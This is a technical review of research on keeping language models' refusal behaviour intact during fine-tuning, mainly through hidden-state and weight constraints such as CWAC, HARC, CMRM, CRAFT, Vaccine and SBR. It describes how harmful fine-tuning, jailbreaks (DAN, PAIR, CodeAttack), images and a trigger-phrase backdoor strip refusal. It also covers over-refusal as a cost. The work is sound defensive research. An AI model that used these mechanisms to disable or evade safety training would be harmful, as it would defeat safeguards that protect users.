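This is better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with LoRA. Safety improves steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and a weight of 0.1 removes most of the damage while lowering task performance by less than one point. However, the attack success rates are hard to reconcile with those in the main test. In this experiment, the model's rate was 7% before any training and returned to 7% only under the strongest penalty, but the main table reports 2% or less after a harmful attack. The two experiments may have used different prompts or scoring.

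### Constraining weights as well as hidden states

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a penalty on hidden states is not enough by itself, and neither is a limit on weight changes. They consider one layer with weights $W$, input $h$ and output $y = f(Wh)$, where $f$ acts on each entry separately. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

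$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big( W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0 \big),$$

where the subscript 0 marks values before training and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The approximation leaves out the product $\Delta W \Delta h$, which is small when both changes are small.

Holding the weights fixed removes only the second term, and holding the input fixed removes only the first. With single numbers and no $f$, let $W_0 = 2$ and $h_0 = 3$, so the output is 6. If the input rises to 4 while the weight stays at 2, the output becomes 8. If the weight rises to 3 while the input stays at 3, the output becomes 9.

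The argument against using hidden-state penalties alone is valid but limited. Such a penalty holds hidden states in place on a set of reference prompts. On a new harmful prompt with a different hidden state $h'$, the changed weights add $\Delta W h'$, which the penalty does not limit.

The case against weight constraints alone depends on looking at one layer in isolation. For a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if training has changed weights earlier in the network. If a method kept every weight matrix from changing its output on harmful prompts, $\Delta h$ would also be zero on those prompts. The argument therefore applies to methods that constrain only some of the weights, such as Peng and colleagues' own. Their method constrains one matrix in each intermediate layer, the one that writes the MLP's output into the running vector.

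Their method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), limits both. For the weights, they collect that matrix's inputs on harmful prompts that the safe model refuses, and put them in the columns of a table $X$. They then find the directions in which these inputs barely vary from zero, and project every weight update onto those directions with a matrix $\Pi$, so that

$$(W + \Delta W\,\Pi)\,X \approx W X .$$

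For example, if all harmful inputs pointed along $(1,0)$, $\Pi$ would erase the first column of every update and leave the second. The layer could still learn from inputs with a nonzero second entry, but its output on harmful inputs would stay the same.

For the hidden states, CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Peng and colleagues trained it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. They selected the 100 features most relevant to safety and penalised their movement on harmful prompts:

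$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big\lVert z_b - z_b^{\,0} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_b$ holds the chosen features for harmful prompt $b$, $z_b^{\,0}$ holds their values before training, and $B$ is the number of harmful prompts in the batch. Unlike the other penalties, this one acts on harmful prompts at every step. The autoencoder takes about 6.5 hours to train on one processor, but a developer can reuse it whenever they fine-tune the same model.

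Peng and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, and measured the share of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Averaged over the three tasks, CWAC lowered this share from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama 2 and from 64.5% to 24.2% in Mistral, while task accuracy was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. On every model, CWAC had the lowest average of the seven methods compared. When Llama 2 was trained on film reviews with 5% harmful examples in the data, 10.5% of its answers were flagged with CWAC, compared with 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful, the shares were 30.8% and 82.0%.

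Runs with each constraint alone test the argument for combining them. The averages in the table are recalculated from the unsafe shares for the three tasks, because two of the printed averages do not match the task scores.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hidden states only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 19.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
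| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 31.9% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Either constraint alone removes more than half of the unsafe answers. The weight constraint works better than the hidden-state penalty on all four models, and on Mistral it also works better than the combination. Combining them helps on the other three models, by about 2 to 7 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between experiments, since ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 on the same three tasks left 66.0% of answers unsafe in the main comparison and 52.2% here. The results support using a weight constraint alongside a hidden-state penalty, but they don't show that both are necessary.

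### What each penalty leaves free to change

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. On inputs where the penalty applies, fixing the state's projection onto one direction leaves it free to move in the other 4,095. Fixing its projection onto a four-dimensional subspace, the size in Asif and Amiri's analysis of this model, leaves 4,092, and matching the full state leaves none.

This difference affects which inputs a method can use. If a penalty matched the full hidden state of every token in the task data, at every layer, a model that satisfied it would give the same answers as before, because the final hidden state determines the next token. Full-state methods therefore need to apply their penalty to other inputs where the developer wants the behaviour to stay the same, such as harmful prompts. A penalty on a few directions can use the task data, because it leaves most of the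 space available for learning.

| Penalty | Inputs | What it holds in place | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (ProCon, Safety-Direction Penalty) | Task data | One number per layer and token | All perpendicular movement, and behaviour on harmful prompts unlike the task data |
| Subspace (RefusalGuard) | Task data | The part of each edit inside the subspace | Edits outside the subspace, and their effects in later layers |
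| Selected features (CWAC, hidden-state part) | Harmful prompts | 100 features | All other features, and states on different prompts |
| Full state | Harmful prompts | The whole vector at chosen layers and tokens | Other layers and tokens, and states on different prompts |

The narrower penalties rely on two assumptions. The first, as the earlier example with two entries showed, is that the chosen directions capture everything refusal depends on. A larger subspace is more likely to capture it all but leaves fewer directions free for learning the task. The second is that holding states in place on harmless examples also holds them in place on harmful prompts. Zhu and colleagues checked this by measuring how far states moved on harmful prompts. This check takes little compute and is worth doing with any penalty of this kind.

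Matching the full hidden state on harmful prompts requires neither assumption for the prompts in the training set. But a differently worded request, or one hidden in a long conversation, may produce states that the penalty never constrained. None of the four studies compared matching a direction, a subspace and the full state using the same model and training data, so it is unclear which of these weaknesses matters most in practice.

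A defence can also keep the relevant directions fairly stable without penalising their movement. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents SafeHold, a training-time defence for models that write code. Harmful fine-tuning turned the models' harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4 degrees without SafeHold and 20.4 degrees with it, although SafeHold's training objective contains no term for angles. Across five models, the probability that an answer opens with a refusal was 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning, 0.03 to 0.07 after it, and 0.34 to 0.77 when SafeHold was used. Du and colleagues take the success of ProCon as evidence that drift in the refusal direction causes the loss of refusal. SafeHold's results fit that view, but they fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that the direction stays in place because the model has kept refusing.

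## Matching across layers, token positions and input types

The methods described so far take safe hidden states from another copy of the model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a pruned version. Within a single model, hidden states can also be safer at some layers, token positions or input types than at others. For example, a model may detect harm partway through its reasoning but then fail to refuse, or it may refuse a request in plain text but comply when the same request includes a picture. Several methods use the safer states to guide the less safe ones. Some do this by training the weights, while others edit hidden states each time the model runs, which needs no training but adds computation to every request.

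### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for where reasoning models stop heading towards a refusal. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from the last layer, at the last token before the answer. This token belongs to a short, fixed template that closes the reasoning. The refused examples were harmful prompts from AdvBench, and the answered ones were harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

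In models that often answer harmful requests, including DeepSeek's distilled models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the closing template tokens. This fall, called the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers and small or absent in models that refuse reliably. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen3 models refuse more often with reasoning off.

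Yin and colleagues interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse. The probe can't establish this, because every refused prompt in its examples was harmful and every answered one was harmless, so it could score well just by detecting harm. The score may also mean different things at different positions. A last-layer hidden state mainly determines the next token. At the end of the template, that token is the first word of the answer, so refusals and compliant answers should be easy to tell apart. In the middle of the reasoning, a high score may only mean that the text is about harm. It is safer to conclude that these models detect harm while reasoning and then don't act on it, as in Zhu and colleagues' probe results. A probe trained only on harmful prompts, some refused and some answered, would test for an intention to refuse.

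To find the cause of the fall, they ran the output of each attention head through the probe by itself:

$$s_{i,k} = w^\top \Delta h_{i,k} + b,$$

where $\Delta h_{i,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $i$ adds to the running vector at the cliff, and $w$ and $b$ come from the probe. A small number of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, pushed the score down strongly. Setting the worst 3% of heads to zero brought the harmful response rate below 10%. This is an edit at run time, and it is better evidence about cause than the probe because the answers themselves changed.

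This still does not prove that these heads exist to suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues warn that removing many heads can make the model's text collapse into nonsense, which a safety classifier may count as safe. They tested the edited models on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, so the edit may also have made the models refuse harmless prompts.

Their practical repair, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the probe to choose training data. Each example gets a score $I - I'$, where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. An example that peaks at 0.9 and ends at 0.2 scores 0.7, so it ranks above one with the same peak that ends at 0.8. They fine-tuned on the 700 highest-scoring examples out of 40,000 from WildJailbreak. The aim is to keep the refusal score high through to the answer, but this is ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss term for matching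 hidden states. The table gives harmful response rates and, in the last two columns, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
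| 5,600 chosen by Llama Guard | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit and lowered accuracy by about one point instead of two or more. But the table has no row for 700 randomly chosen examples. Those might have done as well, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring some of their damaged models back to 0%. The experiment shows that a small dataset can be enough, but we can't tell from it whether the cliff is a good way to choose one.

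Later work on one of the same models points to a different part of the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights into DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of it. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained version refused and the original answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. The MLPs in this model have about seven times as many weights as attention, which may explain part of the gap. Copying the MLP weights also led the model to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, though Zong and colleagues had picked those prompts because the safety-trained version wrongly refused them.

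The two results can both be true. Certain heads may block refusal in the damaged model, while safety training restores it mostly through the MLPs. But if safety training worked mainly by changing what those heads do, the attention weights should have restored more than 8 refusals.

### Early layers, late layers and the gap between two directions

An older method is meant to spread refusal over more layers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from chat models until the models answered harmful prompts. Removing early layers most often had this effect, and the researchers selected layers 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral 7B.

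They then gave the intact models successful jailbreaks and decoded the hidden state at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Suppose a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure", the word the model actually produced, 0.4. Its toxic score is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. Layers that averaged above 0.5 became targets, which in both models were layers 29 to 31. The training loss is

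$$L_{\mathrm{edit}} = -\log P\big(Y_{\mathrm{safe}} \mid X_{\mathrm{harm}}, h_t\big),$$

where $Y_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is a written refusal to the harmful prompt $X_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state at target layer $t$. To lower it, they changed the weights of the selected early layers and of layers 13 to 15, and left the target layers themselves alone. Despite the word "editing", this is training, and it matches decoded words instead of vectors. Any hidden state that decodes into the refusal will do. Averaged over the jailbreaks tested, the attack success rate fell to 11.3% in Mistral and to nearly zero in Llama 2.

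Removing an early layer disturbs every layer after it, so the removal test shows that refusal depends on these layers but not that it is located in them. Zong and colleagues found a different location when they copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers. Copying layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals of any single block, 13 out of 100. The blocks also interacted, since the model refused 64 prompts with six of the seven blocks copied and 61 with all seven. A short list of safety layers seems unlikely to apply to every model and test. SafeReAct matches every fifth layer, which at least avoids having to find such a list.

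HARC starts from the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Chua and colleagues measured how three jailbreaks change the hidden states at layer 27, at the end of the prompt. DAN, which asks the model to play a persona without rules, kept the projection on the harmfulness direction high but lowered the projection on the refusal direction. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, left both projections about the same as for harmless prompts. While the model was writing its answer, both projections under DAN and PAIR were similar to those for ordinary harmful answers.

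These are correlations, and the PAIR result doesn't fit the theory well. The model complied even though its hidden states had a high projection onto the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, so a high projection there doesn't guarantee a refusal.

HARC trains the two projections to rise together on harmful prompts. Let $p_{\mathrm{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the last token of the request, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the template token that follows. The losses on harmful and harmless prompts are

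$$L_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\mathrm{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad L_{\mathrm{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\mathrm{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. A harmful prompt with cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. The same losses apply to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with directions extracted there. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalise changes to its word probabilities on harmless ones. Since training moves the directions, Chua and colleagues extract them again every 200 steps. They apply the losses at layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, where harmfulness and refusal are well separated.

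The formula adds two separate penalties and doesn't tie one projection to the other, although Chua and colleagues describe the method as coupling. Any link between the projections has to come from the training examples, which push both up at once. The directions did become more alike in the trained layers and in later layers.

A comparison on the same training data shows what each part contributes. The harm score is the average over the PAIR, CodeAttack and PAP (persuasive wording) attacks. The paper calls it an attack success rate, but its appendix defines it as a judge's mean rating on a 1–5 scale, rescaled to 0–1.

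| Training | Llama 8B, harm score | Llama 8B, XSTest refusals | Qwen 7B, harm score | Qwen 7B, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Written refusals | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusals and ability penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with prompt losses | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with answer losses | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
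| The same, with both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Adding the direction losses to otherwise identical training roughly halves the remaining harm, which is good evidence that these losses matter. Acting on both positions is no better against attacks than acting on the prompt alone, but it causes fewer refusals of harmless prompts. This reduction is clear in Qwen and amounts to about one prompt in Llama.

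That advantage did not hold in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the harm score over four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, but the refusal rate on harmless requests from another collection, CoCoNot, rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. In Qwen2.5-72B, the harm score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, and the refusal rate on those requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

CodeAttack also remained largely effective on the small models, with harm scores of 0.290 and 0.340 after training, down from 0.350 and 0.417. This is probably because the training data contained few harmful requests disguised as code, so the loss seldom acted on hidden states of this kind. Chua and colleagues instead argue that CodeAttack's hidden states are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the loss with almost no gradient. But the gradient of a cosine with respect to the hidden state $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}\,/\,\lVert h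 \rVert$, which is greatest when $h$ is perpendicular to the direction.

### Why an image can switch off refusal

A vision-language model usually connects an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector, which turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model treats as extra tokens. The language model learned to refuse harmful requests by training on text. The later training on images contains few harmful examples, so nothing makes the hidden states for images resemble those for text in the ways that refusal depends on.

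Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests without the pictures and 61.5% with them. With a blank image the rate was 56.9%, so the content of the picture made little difference.

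Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), edits hidden states at run time. It estimates what the mere presence of an image does to the last token's hidden state and reverses it in every layer:

$$h^{*} = h_{\mathrm{image}} + \alpha\,\big(h_{\mathrm{text}} - h_{\mathrm{blank}}\big).$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{image}}$ is the state with the real picture, $h_{\mathrm{text}}$ the state without any picture and $h_{\mathrm{blank}}$ the state with a meaningless picture. The last formula in the paper's derivation has the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's description. One version computes the difference for each request, and another, which needs less computation, uses a single direction extracted from a whole dataset. The table gives unsafe answers on VLSafe. ShareGPT4V is another model of the same design.

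| Model | Text only | With picture | CMRM, one direction | CMRM, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 61.53% | 5.41% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 31.80% | 4.95% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 57.09% | 1.91% | 1.46% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula for the per-request version rearranges to $h_{\mathrm{text}} + (h_{\mathrm{image}} - h_{\mathrm{blank}})$, the text-only state plus the difference between the states with the real picture and a blank one. The pictures in VLSafe are irrelevant to the requests, so this difference may be small. The model would then behave almost as if it had seen only text, which makes the method's success less surprising. The single direction is a stricter test. It was extracted from VLSafe, and on a different set of jailbreak prompts it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 6.1%. Because the weights stay fixed,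 this is fairly direct evidence that the shift in hidden states, or something that comes with it, weakens refusal.

The per-request version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the science questions in ScienceQA from 68.0% to 66.1%. It also needs extra runs through the model for every request. Setting the edit strength $\alpha$ to 2 pushed hidden states well outside their normal range and spoiled the answers.

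A harmful picture is a harder case, because the text alone gives the model nothing to refuse. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models to describe harmful content, given either as an image or as a caption of that image. LLaVA-1.6 refused between 12% and 52% of the captions, depending on the subject, and under 2% of the images. At the layers where the probability of words such as "sorry" rises most, the hidden states for images and their captions were not very similar.

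To test whether this mismatch was the cause, they added the caption's average hidden state to every image token, five layers at a time. Refusals rose, with the largest increase at the layers just mentioned. But the added states carry the caption's content, so the model may have responded to the harmful text itself, which would happen whatever had gone wrong with the image.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment (TGA), is a true matching loss, and it applies while the vision-language model is being built. Let $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ be the average hidden states at layer $j$ for an image, a caption of it written by another model, and a related text retrieved from a large collection. The loss is

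$$L_{\mathrm{guide}} = \sum_j \Big[ -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{\cos(R_j, C_j) - \cos(I_j, C_j)}\big) \Big].$$

The negative cosine pulls the image's state towards the caption's. The logarithm grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, so training pushes the image's state to be closer to the caption's than that of a text only roughly on topic. Training used LLaVA's usual set of about 1.2 million examples and no safety examples with images.

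The resulting model refused 9% to 31% of the harmful images, depending on the subject. This is far more than LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. The language model itself refused only 12% to 52% of the captions, and matching images to text can't transfer more refusal than the model shows on text. TGA reached 53% to 77% of the caption refusal rates. Scores on ordinary vision tasks were about the same as LLaVA's.

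TGA also gives the model the retrieved text when it answers, which alone could have caused the refusals. But Xu and colleagues found that the retrieved text did not significantly help an ordinary LLaVA model, and that TGA remained safer than LLaVA even without the text. The harmful subjects include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and refusing to describe a photograph of a cigarette helps nobody, so it is less clear that all of these refusals are desirable.

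All the vision-language models in these two studies date from 2023 or early 2024. Newer models may have had safety training on images, which could considerably change how large the problem is and how much either method helps.

### Rewarding safe hidden states in the reasoning

A safe answer can follow harmful reasoning. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* presents CRAFT, which uses hidden states to train the reasoning and the answer together. CRAFT takes the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning and maps it to a shorter vector $z$. A preparatory stage arranges these vectors into three groups, for safe reasoning, unsafe reasoning and "rethink" cases in between. This stage also trains a scorer that turns $z$ into a probability of safety, $p_z$.

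Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{hidden}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\mathrm{rethink}}),$$

$$R_{\mathrm{text}} = 2p_y - 1, \qquad R_{\mathrm{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - p_y|.$$

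Each $\mu$ is the centre of one group, and $p_y$ is an outside judge's probability that the final answer is safe. If the answer looks safe ($p_y = 0.9$) but the hidden state does not ($p_z = 0.2$), the consistency reward is only 0.3. CRAFT changes the weights, and it uses the hidden state much like a second judge's score, in this case for the reasoning. It doesn't match each prompt's hidden states to a reference.

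The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on JailbreakBench. The reasoning column gives the share that GPT-4o classified as harmful, and the answer column gives the score from StrongReject, an automatic grader of harmful answers. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Version | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.687 | 0.370 |
| Text reward only | 0.536 | 0.260 |
| Without consistency reward | 0.447 | 0.228 |
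| Without hidden-state reward | 0.424 | 0.218 |
| Without text reward | 0.373 | 0.167 |
| Full CRAFT | 0.165 | 0.056 |

On DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, the full method lowered the two figures from 0.690 to 0.051 and from 0.450 to 0.001. The next-best method, IPO, which replaces unsafe reasoning steps, reached 0.057 and 0.003, so the full method's advantage was slight. The advantage was somewhat larger on the Qwen model, where IPO reached 0.197 and 0.093. StrongReject also supplied the text reward during training, which could have made the results look better, but Llama Guard gave similar figures and CRAFT still had the best average on both models. Average scores on mathematics and coding tests rose slightly.

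The ablation suggests that the hidden-state rewards matter, but the runs may have been too short for a fair comparison. Training on the text reward alone improved the answer score only from 0.370 to 0.260, even though the same grader produces both the reward and the score. Reinforcement learning can usually improve the score it optimises by more than this. CRAFT's training also includes harmless prompts, because safety data alone made the models refuse too much, but the paper gives no over-refusal scores to show how well this worked.

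*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* also offers a proof that the consistency reward rules out unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer, but the proof establishes only that two scores, $p_z$ and $p_y$, agree. It assumes that a small change to the model can shift $z$ without changing the model's output. Such a change could bring $p_z$ into line with $p_y$ and earn the full consistency reward without altering a word of the reasoning. The evidence that the reasoning itself became safer comes from GPT-4o's and Llama Guard's assessments of the text.

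## Tests against training and prompts meant to defeat refusal

Someone who wants a model to stop refusing can fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This is a harder test for hidden-state matching than ordinary fine-tuning, because every harmful example trains the model to leave the safe states that the method tries to preserve. Lu and colleagues designed Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) for this situation. They first tested the common assumption that a model stays safe as long as its hidden states stay close to their original values.

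### Small drift, many harmful answers

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its hidden states and those of the safe model at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed near 35, but the harmful response rate rose from 12% to 59%. A model trained on 500 film reviews without the penalty drifted further from the safe model. Limiting how far the weights could move worked no better. In that test, the harmful response rate rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

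The earlier example with two entries showed that the distance from a reference state doesn't determine how much the projection on the refusal direction changes. This is enough to explain the result. An average over layers can also stay level while movement shifts from early layers to late ones. The experiment therefore shows that total drift is a poor measure of safety. Another measure of hidden states, such as movement along a refusal direction, might have detected the change, but Lu and colleagues did not report that movement.

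They also confined harmful training to small, randomly chosen parts of the space of weight changes. All eight trials produced harmful response rates above 65%, and the eight weight changes were nearly perpendicular to one another. They conclude that many independent weight changes can lead to harmful behaviour. These changes may be less independent than they look, because two perpendicular weight changes can respond to different parts of the input and still push the hidden state in the same direction.

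The assumption about drift goes back to Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), whose *Vaccine* was one of the first defences against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 on film reviews mixed with harmful examples and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers moved on safety data. Drift and harmful answers both increased with the share of harmful examples, so the researchers conjectured that drift causes the loss of refusal.

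Their method, also called Vaccine, prepares the model for drift during its safety training. Each step finds the shift in hidden states that does most to spoil the safe answers, and then trains the model to give those answers despite the shift:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \; L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

Here $\epsilon_l$ is the shift at layer $l$, $\rho$ limits the total size of the shifts, $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, and $g$ joins the gradients of all layers. For example, with one layer, a gradient of $(3,4)$ and $\rho = 2$, the shift is $(1.2, 1.6)$. Finding the shift takes an extra pass through the model, so each training step takes about twice as long.

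The gains were modest. With 5% harmful examples in the user's data, 42.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful examples, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%. These figures are so high partly because the model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the test prompts before it saw any user data.

The drift experiment is stronger evidence against the conjecture than against Vaccine, which tries to make the model tolerate drift during fine-tuning rather than limit it. Even so, Vaccine had little effect in Lu and colleagues' own comparison, described below.

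### Anchoring the final hidden state

SBR constrains much less of the model. Before fine-tuning, the developer gives the safe model a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and stores the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the same states close to the stored ones:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_k) \big\rVert^2 .$$

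$L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the user's data, including any harmful examples in it, and $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the anchors. The main experiments use eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$. The developer has to store only eight vectors, and training takes about 7% longer.

Because the penalty is squared, it limits movement without stopping it. Suppose there is one anchor, and moving its state lowers the task loss by $g$ per unit of distance. The total loss is lowest at a displacement of $g/(2\lambda)$. If $g$ is 10, the state moves by 1 when $\lambda$ is 5, by 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 50 and by 0.025 when $\lambda$ is 200. These numbers apply to the formula as printed, but Lu and colleagues also call the penalty a mean squared error. If their code averages over the vector's 4,096 entries, a $\lambda$ of 50 in the code corresponds to about 0.012 in the formula.

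In the main test, 10% of the training examples were harmful and the rest came from one of four ordinary tasks. Film reviews, news classification and school mathematics had 1,000 examples each, and general instructions had 700. The models trained for 20 passes with LoRA and then answered 1,000 new harmful prompts. Besides Vaccine, the comparison includes the defences Lisa, Booster and DeepAlign. Lisa limits how far the weights move, Booster penalises directions in which harmful training would make fast progress, and DeepAlign keeps the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to those of the safe model. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

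| Training | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70% | 78.07% |
| Vaccine | 62.53% | 73.34% |
| Booster | 62.33% | 73.66% |
| Lisa | 52.45% | 73.50% |
| DeepAlign | 25.10% | 76.04% |
| SBR | 5.68% | 78.17% |

SBR lowered the harmful response rate from 70.70% to 5.68% with no loss in task performance. With film reviews as the task, the rate stayed between 4.1% and 8.2% as the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 30%, and it averaged 6.1% in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3% in Gemma 1.1 7B. SBR still worked after 50 passes over the data, whereas some of the other methods failed as early as the fifth. In another test, the harmful examples taught the model to comply only when a trigger phrase appeared. When the phrase was present, 65.7% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.7% with SBR.

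Once $\lambda$ is large enough, its exact value matters little. On the film-review task, the harmful response rate was 67.8% with no penalty, and 5.8%, 7.2% and 4.1% with $\lambda$ at 50, 100 and 200. A $\lambda$ of 5 was too weak. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.6% with no penalty to 92.9% at the strongest setting. The gap between 7.2% and 4.1% is too large to come only from chance in sampling 1,000 test prompts. But the rate doesn't fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so part of the gap may come from random variation in training.

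Even a single anchor lowered the rate from 67.8% to about 6%, averaged over three runs with randomly drawn prompts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to where harmful prompts lie in the space of final hidden states. The average distance from one anchor, a question about making a bomb, was 2.5 to 100 other harmful prompts and 6.8 to 100 harmless ones. If harmful prompts lie close together, holding one in place may also hold those near it.

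The success with one anchor is striking, but the explanation needs a better test. The harmless prompts were film reviews for classification, which differ from the anchor in form as well as in harmfulness. A harmless question about dangerous chemicals might lie much closer to the anchor. It's also unclear how much the hidden state matters, because Lu and colleagues did not try adding the same eight prompts, with written refusals, to the training data. That approach gave mixed results in earlier tests by Guo and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues.

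### Why anchoring earlier layers failed

Lu and colleagues moved the penalty to other layers to check whether the final layer is special. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful. The rate declined gradually with depth but was still 55.9% at layer 30, and no intermediate layer they tested brought it below 50%. At layer 32, the last one, it was 5.8%.

They attribute this to the layers after the anchor. Each layer adds something to the running vector, so when harmful examples reward compliance, the later layers can learn to add compliance back. An anchor on one token also leaves the other tokens in the prompt unconstrained, and later layers can use those tokens through attention. The comparison is less reliable for the earliest layers, where hidden states tend to be smaller and the same $\lambda$ may penalise a given relative change less. Lu and colleagues do not mention adjusting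 $\lambda$. They also anchored one layer at a time, so the experiment does not show whether anchoring several layers, or every token of the prompt, would work better.

A separate study supports the main point with a stricter constraint. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from six safety-trained models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful examples. They then ran each damaged model while replacing its hidden states at one layer with the original model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. Refusals returned when the replaced layer was beyond a certain depth, around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. This suggested that the layers up to that depth were the ones to protect.

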